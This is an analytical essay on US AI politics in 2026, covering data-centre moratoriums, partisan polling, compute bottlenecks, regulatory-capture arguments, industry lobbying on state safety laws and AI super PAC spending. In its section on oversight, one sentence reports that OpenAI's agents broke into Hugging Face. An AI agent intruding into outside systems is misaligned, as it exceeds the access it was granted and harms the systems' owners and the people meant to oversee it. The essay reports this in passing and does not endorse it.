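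The complaint that data centres raise electricity prices has some basis, though household prices don't always rise faster in states with many of them. Water is a more local problem. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, calls the industry's use of it "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive", because one large campus can strain a small town's supply. Newer cooling systems that recirculate water weaken this objection.

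Many people also resent how the decisions are made. Developers often negotiate under secrecy agreements, and residents learn about a project late. Texas is projected to give up $3.3 billion through its tax exemption for data centres. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters saw officials who closed their schools for lack of money "also giving billions to data centers". In Memphis, Black-led groups fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site and the lack of public oversight. Mahoney writes that for them the dispute is part of a much older one about who benefits from industry and who lives beside it.

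A minority wants a halt because of catastrophic risk. Sanders's bill quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20%. But even Sanders doesn't rely mainly on this argument. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, points out in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that Sanders's statement on the bill started with the environment and electricity, then turned to jobs, and only then to AI safety. Sanders also cited Denver's moratorium as support, though land use and electricity had prompted it.

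Supporters of building data centres cite jobs, tax revenue and competition with China. In the United States, 25% of people think data centres are good for local jobs and 15% think they are bad, according to *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas*, a Pew Research Center analysis by Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues (2026). Many of those jobs are temporary construction work. Purser adds that a data centre can be a large, reliable customer that makes new clean power plants and transmission lines worth building, and that a halt would prevent this. The Cato Institute calls a moratorium a "misguided policy sledgehammer" that would leave the underlying problems of energy policy unsolved.

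### Republicans who join and leaders who hold back

Most new data centres are going to rural areas, where Republicans win most elections. The populist right can therefore attack the projects on behalf of its own voters, and it already distrusts the companies that own them. Fortune (2025) reported that, a year before the midterms, Senator Josh Hawley was worried about uncontrolled building and rising electricity rates. Representative Nancy Mace has since supported a pause in South Carolina, and Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, backed one in August. A conservative can oppose data centres without accepting a new federal agency or a forecast about superintelligence, and conservatives have long defended the power that a county uses when it refuses a permit.

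Most Republicans in Congress do not support a halt. They prefer the voluntary pledges that technology companies signed at the White House in March, according to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026). The pledges commit developers to buying, bringing or building their own power, so Republicans can promise to protect household bills without opposing the president or slowing the race with China. In October Trump suggested that developers pay a "dividend" to communities, and claimed that unpopular data centres had become "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck".

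Democratic leaders in Congress are cautious too. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for energy, surprised his colleagues in June by endorsing a national moratorium. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, responded that it was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment" (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, said a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China". Governor Wes Moore of Maryland took a middle position, proposing rules but no pause (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*).

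Support for halting data-centre construction is more common among governors than in Congress. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) classified the winners of November's elections by their public statements. Of the 34 governors whose races had been decided, 12 supported bans or moratoriums, compared with 61 of 393 members of Congress. Governors hear directly from people who live near a site and can often stop a permit without waiting for a legislature. Members of Congress who support a national halt also have to explain how it would affect the country's position against China.

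### Is the gap between the parties growing?

Opposition to data centres has grown fast. Heatmap, a news and research company, has asked voters the same question four times. In August 2025, 43% were in favour of a data centre near where they live and 42% were against. A year later 75% were against, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Other polls have found less opposition. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gives a figure of 57% for late November.

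Democrats are more opposed to data centres than Republicans in every poll that gives figures for both. Pew surveyed 8,512 adults in January. *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder, 2026) reports later figures from Gallup. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adult citizens in June and July, and the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a July poll for Politico that grouped respondents by their 2024 vote.

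| View | Survey (all 2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres are mostly bad for the environment | Pew, January | 50% | 31% | 19 |
| Data centres are mostly bad for home energy costs | Pew, January | 44% | 33% | 11 |
| Oppose AI data centres in their area | Gallup, by June | 75% | 63% | 12 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | Annenberg, June–July | 69% | 54% | 15 |
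| Oppose a data centre within three miles of home | Politico, July | 53% (Harris voters) | 33% (Trump voters) | 20 |

Heatmap's August poll makes the gap between the parties look larger. TechRadar reports that opponents outnumbered supporters by 75 points among Democrats and by 43 among Republicans, a difference of 32 points. But when one percent of respondents switch sides, the margin changes by two points, because one side loses a point and the other gains one. If nobody had been undecided, these margins would mean that about 88% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans were opposed, a gap of 16 points.

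These polls asked different questions, so the gaps in the table can't be read as a trend. The Politico poll is more useful here because it repeated a question. Between January and July, support for a nearby data centre fell from 36% to 22% among Harris voters and from 45% to 34% among Trump voters, according to BTW Media. The gap grew from 9 points to 12, which could easily be chance. Support fell in both groups, probably a little faster among Democrats.

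Politicians show stronger signs of division. Data Center Watch found that 23% of the Democrats elected to Congress supported a ban or moratorium, compared with 3% of the Republicans. Among governors the figures were 50% and 8%, and the only Republican in favour was Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, who has proposed a temporary pause in her state's 2027 budget. Democrats ran almost 80% of the 579 campaign advertisements that mentioned data centres in the closest races, and nearly all were negative. In the Politico Poll's October survey, nearly half named Republicans as the party most eager to build, up from 38% in January, a sign that voters had begun to notice the difference. Voters can now take a cue from their party on data centres, although most Republican voters have not yet done so.

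Opposing a nearby data centre is also different from supporting a national halt. A person can object to one three miles away and be content with one in the next state, and that possibility is the main weakness of a halt as a safety measure.

### How a shortage of compute could slow AI

The time it takes to train a model depends on how many calculations the training needs and how many the company's chips can do each second. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law, and a company has 100,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second:

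10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

With half as many chips, the same training would take 58 days. An extra month on one model would hardly matter, but a shortage would also affect the experiments, which use far more compute. Researchers would have to try fewer ideas, and each failed attempt would take longer.

A halt on building data centres could slow frontier AI considerably. Companies would keep the chips they already have, but the number would stop growing. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months. If a company's total compute grew at that rate, it would increase about 3.3 times in a year, so a complete freeze would leave the company after a year with about 30% of the compute it would otherwise have had.

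The state halts all fall well short of a complete freeze. Most stop new permits but let sites already under construction open on schedule, so the first effects might not appear for a year or more. Even then, companies could reduce them in at least four ways.

### Moving to another state

A developer who can't build in one state can look for land in the next. Suppose a state has 5% of the country's planned capacity and 80% of it moves elsewhere after a halt:

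5% × (1 − 0.80) = 1%

The state has stopped all planned data-centre construction within its borders, which cuts the country's planned capacity by 1%. If national compute also doubled every seven months, a 1% shortfall would set the country back about three days. The actual delay would be shorter, because the 1% is a share of planned construction and existing sites are unaffected.

A halt in Texas could have a much larger effect. If the state had 25% of planned capacity and the same 80% of it moved elsewhere, the national loss would be 5%, or about 16 days. But other states might struggle to find land and power for so much construction at short notice. If only 40% could move, the loss would be 15%, or about seven weeks. The effect of a halt therefore depends heavily on how many other places are still willing to build, and several states acting together could achieve much more than the sum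 of their separate effects.

The 80% is an assumption, since nobody appears to have measured the true rate, but developers do move. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis, and uses the case to argue for a national moratorium. The institute's companion proposal, *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*, concedes that city and county halts can push building into neighbouring areas with weaker protections. Residents there may face the noise and higher bills, while AI development continues as before.

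### Moving abroad

A national halt would stop companies from moving their projects to another state, but not to another country. Purser expects companies to build in places with weaker environmental standards, and cites a projection that data-centre capacity in the Middle East will rise from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. The United States would then lose some of its influence over the industry, since American inspectors can enter a data centre in Ohio more easily than one in Saudi Arabia.

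Sanders's bill tries to prevent this by banning sales of AI computing hardware to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium. The United States has no such laws, and few if any of its allies would qualify, so the bill would cut off Britain and Japan as well as the Gulf states. Purser objects that a foreign government would have to adopt American priorities on labour and the environment, many of them unrelated to AI safety, before it could buy chips. She would rather use America's influence over the chip supply to negotiate only about safety, because that influence is already shrinking. Long export bans encourage countries such as China to make their own chips and get more out of the ones they have.

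### Using existing chips better

Companies can also make progress without new buildings. Engineers find training methods that need fewer calculations. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so replacing the chips in an old data centre can increase its computing power. New York's order applies to new projects, while Sanders's bill would forbid upgrades, but no building law can stop programmers from writing more efficient software. A shortage of compute would give companies a stronger reason to look for such improvements but leave them fewer chips for the experiments needed to find them.

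A lab can also change what it uses its chips for, since companies often use the same data centres to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. If compute ran short, a company could raise its prices, serve fewer customers and give the freed chips to its researchers. The public would notice the halt first, and the work that worries safety researchers could be the last to slow down.

### Catching up afterwards

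During a temporary halt, developers can still buy land, order transformers, design sites and apply for grid connections, then build faster than usual when the halt ends. How completely they catch up depends partly on the chip makers. If factories keep producing and the chips pile up in warehouses, companies could recover most of the lost compute within months of opening their data centres. If chip makers cut production because their customers have nowhere to install the chips, the shortage would last longer.

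Catching up quickly after a halt could also be dangerous. If companies install several years' worth of chips in a few months, their models might improve faster than their safety teams can test them. Companies can prepare to catch up quickly more easily when a halt has a fixed end date, like New York's, than when its end depends on a new law.

### Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin

Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of concerns about energy and land. Building in the region continued, and Purser notes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. This fits the argument that a halt in one country moves construction to others, but the companies might have built there anyway because of the cheaper land and growing economies.

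Amsterdam paused new data centres in 2019, and Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped accepting new ones around Dublin in 2022. These restrictions began before ChatGPT appeared and were meant to relieve crowded land and electricity grids, so they are poor tests of whether a halt can slow AI. A halt aimed at AI might push more building elsewhere than these restrictions did, because companies can train models wherever power is cheap, whereas banks and video services often want their computers close to their customers so that pages load quickly.

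### A halt as time or bargaining power

Supporters can reply that even an imperfect halt gives governments time to write rules. Cardinal News, a Virginia news site, makes this case but adds a condition: "A pause is only worth something if the government that imposes it uses it." Otherwise the pause calms anxious voters and no further policy follows. A state can realistically use a pause to protect its residents, because a year is enough to decide who pays for a power line. A pause is less useful for frontier safety, because a state pause delays AI by days or weeks and a legislature needs months to pass a law.

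Bargaining power is a better argument for a halt. Companies lose money while their projects wait, so they have a reason to accept rules they would otherwise fight. But Hinojosa's conditions concern utility bills, water, labour and local consent, and the state bills that Bernard counted hardly mention AI. A company that met such conditions would get its permit without making its models any safer.

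Support for halting construction may also fade if companies offer enough in return. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide moratoriums softens when companies commit to paying the related electricity costs and reducing damage to the local environment. Trump's proposed dividend likewise relies on people dropping their opposition when they are offered a benefit. People who campaign about electricity in order to slow AI could lose allies to such offers, and neighbours who discover the campaign's real aim may feel used.

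One reader of the Asterisk essay defended Sanders's approach as a way to build a coalition, arguing that people might listen to warnings about AI if legislation also took their jobs and household bills seriously. That is possible, and a campaign could honestly raise both concerns if it stated them openly. So far, though, economic concerns seem to have displaced the warnings about AI. Sanders presented his bill as protection for humanity, but most of its conditions are about wages, subsidies and electricity.

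### Why a halt can't replace oversight

In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argue that governments need to hold the companies accountable. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the socialist left and calls blocking data centres "a tempting shortcut". Purser describes the moratorium as a "double-bank shot", a billiards shot in which the ball has to bounce twice, because the government regulates buildings to limit compute, which is in turn meant to slow the growth of AI's abilities.

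The security failures of 2026 support this objection. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using computers that already existed, so a halt on new buildings would not have stopped them. A halt would also apply equally to a lab that tests its models thoroughly and a rival that doesn't test at all. Sanders's definition would even cover some sites that do ordinary cloud computing, since AI made up only about a quarter of data-centre work in 2025.

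Purser wants Congress to regulate the technology directly, with compulsory evaluations of frontier models, a stronger government testing institute, chip export controls and protection for employees who report dangers. Sanders could answer that his bill combines regulation with a halt, since it makes government approval of AI products a condition for ending the halt. But Congress could require that approval without stopping any construction, and would find the votes more easily if it didn't also have to settle union wages and climate policy.

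A halt would still add something if people believed AI was improving too quickly for any regulator to keep up. Slower growth in compute would then be useful in itself, and the best halt would be national, with agreements with other countries and limits on upgrades. The measures states have adopted are much weaker, and few of the people who wrote them intended to slow AI.

A state that wants to reduce the risk could instead permit a data centre on condition that any company training frontier models there reports serious incidents and admits independent inspectors. The company might move, or the Trump administration might sue, as it did over Colorado's AI law. Texas would be in the best position to try this, because it has a quarter of the country's planned construction, which developers would find hard to put anywhere else. Hinojosa's published terms cover a data centre's effects on the town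 around it, but not the models inside.

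## Is AI safety regulation a case of regulatory capture?

Inspections, audits and safety tests cost money. A company with billions in revenue could easily absorb the expense, but the same expense might deter a newcomer. Critics on the right believe that some AI companies support safety rules for this reason. Critics on the left accuse the companies of using money and access to keep the rules weak. Both groups call this regulatory capture, although their accusations imply opposite behaviour by the companies.

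### Stigler's theory

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler challenged the belief that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He argued that, as a rule, an industry obtains its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", but it has become closely identified with the idea.

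Stigler asked why an industry with political influence would want regulation instead of cash. His example was the limit on oil imports, which by his figures cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. A cash subsidy of half that amount would have been worth as much to the refiners, except that they would have had to share it with every new company that entered the business. A rule that keeps rivals out avoids this problem, so Stigler concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

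An industry can also use regulation against a different industry. In the early 1930s, when lorries were taking business from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more. Serving a second station made a lorry a competitor to the railways without making a heavy load any more dangerous.

Stigler admitted that some regulation hurts the industry it covers, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but he treated these cases as exceptions. A favourable article in ProMarket lists this as the first weakness of his work, saying that he "overclaims". His theory gives a good reason to ask who gains from a rule, but answering that question requires examining the rule itself.

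### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, another economist, began reviewing proposed federal regulations in 1976. He expected businesses to oppose costly rules, but some were afraid he would get rid of the rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because drinkers can't go to a bar instead. The Baptists' moral argument gives the law a public justification, so the bootleggers can profit from it even if the two groups never cooperate.

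Yandle's theory explains why particular groups support a law, but not whether drinking is harmful or whether closing the bars reduces drinking. Why a company supports an AI safety rule, what the rule does and whether the claimed danger is real are also separate questions. A company can support a good rule for selfish reasons, or sincerely support one that does nothing except ruin its competitors.

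### How a safety rule can favour large companies

Suppose a rule costs every company $1 million a year, whatever its size. For one company with $10 million in revenue and another with $10 billion, the burden is:

$1 million ÷ $10 million = 10% of revenue

$1 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.01% of revenue

If both companies normally have a 20% profit margin, the rule cuts the small company's profit by 50% but the large company's by only 0.05%. The large company might gladly pay that much to get rid of a competitor.

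Waiting for regulatory approval can cost a company more than the paperwork does. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has nothing to sell yet would need another $30 million to survive a three-month wait. An established company could cover its expenses by selling its existing products while it waited.

A rule can also favour one large company over another. Suppose one lab already spends $50 million a year on safety tests and its rival spends $10 million. A law that requires $50 million of testing a year would cost the first lab nothing extra and cost its rival another $40 million. A cynical lab would support this law to hurt its rival, but so would a lab that sincerely cares about safety, because without the law its extra testing puts it at a financial disadvantage. It is therefore hard to infer the lab's motive from its support for the law.

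A rule that favours large companies can still be a good one. Conversable Economist (2022), an economics blog, summarises the views of Sam Peltzman, who defends a less absolute version of Stigler's insight. Peltzman points out that proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and that large drug companies can bear the cost far better than small innovators. The requirement can protect both patients and large companies, and few people would abolish it because it helps the companies.

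### The right's accusation

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Three weeks later the investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. The Baptists in his account sincerely believed that AI could destroy humanity. The bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source developers. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had after the 2008 crash, when reforms meant to restrain them left them larger. Andreessen had money at stake too, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups.

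In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders.

Clark called the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports his defence of California's safety law, SB 53. He said that Anthropic would have preferred one federal standard and had supported the state law only because Congress had not acted. He compared the law's disclosure requirements to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that simple rules now could prevent a much harsher reaction later, of the kind he thought had damaged the nuclear industry. Dario Amodei added a week later that the law's main duties did not apply to companies with less than $500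 million in revenue. He said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption and that many start-ups were Anthropic customers.

The dispute resumed in August 2026 on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker repeated a rumour that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei then wrote that whether regulation serves large companies depends on what the rules are. He said that Anthropic tried to propose rules that would slow frontier companies, including itself, and give smaller competitors an advantage.

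Sacks replied that any AI regulator would become a "DMV for AI". The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is the state office that licenses drivers, and Americans know it for its queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China went ahead without such limits.

This is a fair objection to licensing, which Altman proposed in 2023 and Senator Sanders wants now, but a weak one to SB 53. That law requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release a model. The closest thing to Sacks's queue in 2026 came from the Trump administration, whose officials approved the first users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 one by one.

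Kahn answered Sacks with the example of restaurants. San Francisco regulates them closely and still has more than 3,000, even though large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. But a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier lab. Amazon's data-centre site at New Carlisle cost $35 billion, so even $100 million of safety compliance would add only about 0.3% to a newcomer's cost of building a similar site. The price of compute keeps far more rivals out of frontier AI than a safety rule could. Amodei made a similar point when he wrote that AI naturally concentrates economic power because powerful models need so much compute.

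Sacks also wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". This disagreement is more serious than the one about motives. People who fear misuse will want few people to have the most dangerous models, while those who fear concentrated power will want many people to have them. People can sincerely hold either fear regardless of who profits.

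### The left's accusation

Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, makes the opposite accusation in detail in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). It argues that corporations that dominate the debate over their own regulation tend to get the policies they "paid for", while the public's concerns come second. In *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026), the progressive campaign group Demand Progress describes a website it started to track how one network of AI donors spends money to "kill" safeguards.

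In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which companies make regulation weaker than the public interest requires. Companies can do this by weakening a bill, persuading the government to accept standards that the industry writes for itself, or getting Congress to replace strict state laws with a mild federal one. The White House accord of December 2026 risks the second of these, because the frontier labs will choose and pay their own safety auditors, and an auditor who hopes for more work from a company has a reason not to annoy it.

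Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that the industry's influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. In 15 interviews they named agenda-setting (influencing what policymakers discuss) as a means of influence, and in 13 they named direct advocacy. These are the opinions of a small group, and the companies' record since then is much better evidence of what they want.

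### What the companies lobbied for

If Andreessen is right, we would expect the largest AI companies to welcome compulsory rules and resist exemptions for small competitors. If the left is right, they would instead fight compulsory rules and ask Congress to override state laws. We can check both predictions against three state bills and the fight over pre-emption.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was the strictest of the three. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, build in a way to shut the models down and hire outside auditors, and they could have been sued over catastrophic harm. OpenAI told the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, in a letter that the bill would slow innovation and that such rules should be federal. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Anthropic asked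 legislators to drop a proposed new regulator and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, relies mostly on disclosure. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, and OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it", as The Decoder reports. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs praised its provisions for start-ups but still thought the law could squeeze them out and entrench the biggest companies.

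New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Clark criticised it as too broad and said its fines could endanger smaller companies. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that the bill did not apply to those companies. Trade groups that represent Google and Meta also opposed it. Governor Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

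OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration in March 2025 for federal rules that would override state laws on frontier AI. Three months later, the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google and Meta were urging the Senate to keep a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the ban as too blunt and wanted a federal disclosure standard first.

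| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | Sought a weaker version, then gave it cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| California's SB 53 (law, 2025) | Supported | Accepted after it passed | No public support | No public support | Criticised |
| New York's RAISE Act (law, 2025) | Criticised the first version, welcomed the last | Welcomed the last version | Trade groups opposed it | Trade groups opposed it | Helped to fund a campaign against its sponsor |
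| Federal rules that override state laws | Only with a federal standard | In favour | In favour | In favour | In favour |

The record of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz fits the left's accusation much better than the right's. OpenAI's conduct is the hardest for Andreessen's theory to explain, because the company asked for licensing in 2023, when no one had drafted a law, and a year later opposed a bill that did not require licences.

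Anthropic fits neither accusation well. It supported binding rules that its rivals did not, as Sacks would expect, but it also asked for lighter enforcement and an exemption that protects small competitors. Sacks could reply that Anthropic had first published a safety policy in 2023, so it would have little extra to do under a law that made everyone publish one. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published such policies and would have had little extra to do either, yet they did not support the law.

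Anthropic's motive is uncertain. A reputation for safety may help it win customers and recruit researchers, which would be a selfish reason to support regulation. But its positions have lost it federal contracts and made an enemy of Sacks, which a company interested only in profit might have avoided. If Anthropic was trying to capture the federal government, it had not succeeded by June 2026, when the government put export controls on two of its models.

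A list of companies that opposed a bill isn't enough to support the left's accusation, because a bill can be bad. Some academics and Democratic members of Congress also opposed SB 1047, and Newsom objected that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. To show corrosive capture, a critic has to show that industry pressure made the law worse for the public. The cut in the RAISE Act's fines is a plausible example, since $3 million is trivial for a company worth nearly a trillion dollars. But Hochul also had a respectable reason to rewrite the act, because she wanted companies to face similar rules in New York and California.

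### Do size thresholds spare small companies?

SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to large frontier companies, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with $10 million in revenue therefore pays nothing for them, instead of 10% of its revenue as in the earlier example. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Kahn, or 130 times the threshold. The exemption removes the direct cost on which Andreessen's argument depends, at least for small companies.

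It does less for medium-sized ones. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $600 million in revenue would spend 3.3% of its revenue on it, while Anthropic would spend 0.03%. Lawmakers could reduce this gap by making the duties grow with revenue instead of imposing them all at once.

Regulation can also hurt small companies indirectly. Many start-ups build their products on open-weight models. If a law made developers responsible for everything others did with their models, developers might stop releasing them, and start-ups would lose their supply of models even if the law exempted them. Meta raised this objection to SB 1047. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks, but that is hard because nobody can recall the copies once a model is released.

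Stigler's work suggests that a law whose threshold spares start-ups can still be a case of regulatory capture. Small firms have votes and sympathetic representatives, so they tend to do well in politics even when an industry has obtained the regulation for its own benefit. When the government shared out the right to import oil, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%.

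The exemption also weakens safety, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how much its owner earns. A lab with billions from investors and no product to sell could train a frontier model and avoid the heaviest duties. A threshold based on compute alone would close this gap, but it would cover more and more small companies as chips became cheaper.

### The money in the 2026 elections

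The industry's disagreement over regulation became a contest between two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Public First, formed to oppose Leading the Future, wants stronger safeguards. The table combines the description of both networks in Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed, with figures from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

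| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman of OpenAI's circle | Anthropic |
| Arm that supports Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Arm that supports Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit that can keep its donors secret | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Spending in Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

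Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and promised to follow Sacks's approach to regulation, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the group and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donations on elections. That restriction may have little effect, because a group that can pay for policy work with one donor's money can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Amodei also personally gave $1 million to a super PAC in the same network.

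AI super PACs in both camps spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Of this, $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. Almost all of the difference comes from one Democratic primary, in New York's 12th District, where the two networks spent $21.3 million by Sledge's count. Without that primary, they would have spent about $29 million for each party.

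Leading the Future attacked Bores in that primary, and Public First spent almost twice as much in response. A committee funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen also helped Bores, which brought his outside support to around $18 million, according to City & State (2026). He lost to Micah Lasher in June. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

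Leading the Future's target, Bores, lost, but the seat went to Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them (Fortune, 2026). We can't tell from the result whether the attacks worked, because Bores faced several well-known opponents and voters may have disliked the money on his side as much as the money against him.

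The November elections went worse for the donors. Leading the Future's biggest spending in a competitive race was for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Stan puts its spending on her at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million in AI money. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat, but a Republican it had supported with $960,000 in an Alabama primary lost in November. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

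These defeats are evidence against the claim that the industry can buy elections, but they don't refute the left's accusation. Most of the roughly $10 million that Leading the Future spent on the general election went to safe seats, where it could not have changed the result. White argues that such donations buy or reward loyalty. A senator who would have won anyway may still listen to a donor. How these members vote on pre-emption in the new Congress will test the accusation.

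The advertisements also gave voters little chance to judge what the donors wanted. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that one praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Stigler thought voters would reject many favours to industry if they could vote on each one directly. An advertisement about Trump makes it easier for a donor to seek a favour on AI without public debate.

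### Rules that only the companies have seen

Capture is easier when officials make decisions in private. Anyone can read SB 53, check which companies it covers and argue about whether $500 million is the right threshold. The White House's framework for reviewing frontier models is secret, so start-ups and safety researchers can't tell whether its rules are too strict, too weak or biased towards the companies that saw them.

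Both accusations are plausible here. The right fears that established labs will encourage a test that suits their own methods and is hard for a newcomer to pass, and they could do that. They could also persuade officials to leave out anything inconvenient, as the left fears. Technology leaders reportedly called Trump before he weakened his executive order. That doesn't prove the calls caused the change, but they are closer to corrosive capture than anything in Anthropic's support for SB 53.

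The government has a good reason to keep its hacking test classified, since a published test could help attackers and let companies train their models to pass it. The government could still publish which models must take the test, how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and which companies commented on the draft.

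## Has party politics made the safety debate worse?

In a good debate about AI policy, people would judge a claim by the evidence for it, whoever made it, and each remedy would fit the risk its supporters describe. Laws would define their terms clearly enough for an inspector or a judge to apply them, and expert bodies would survive a change of government. By these standards, the American debate got worse in 2025, when the word "safety" became suspect in Washington, and in some respects better in 2026.

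### Judging the claim or the speaker

In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "safety" standards that matched "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, cites this as an example of some Republicans' belief that "AI safety" is a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Kraus concedes that the term does sometimes cover misinformation, diversity and climate change. But dismissing every safety warning because of how the term is used means ignoring the evidence.

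Some Democrats seem as interested in punishing executives as in questioning them. On election night in November 2026, someone on X suggested "televised trials" of technology executives, and Senator Ed Markey joked in reply about needing to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report the exchange in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They count at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats, so the subpoenas will probably come. These could improve the debate by forcing companies to hand over records about models that nobody outside the company has seen.

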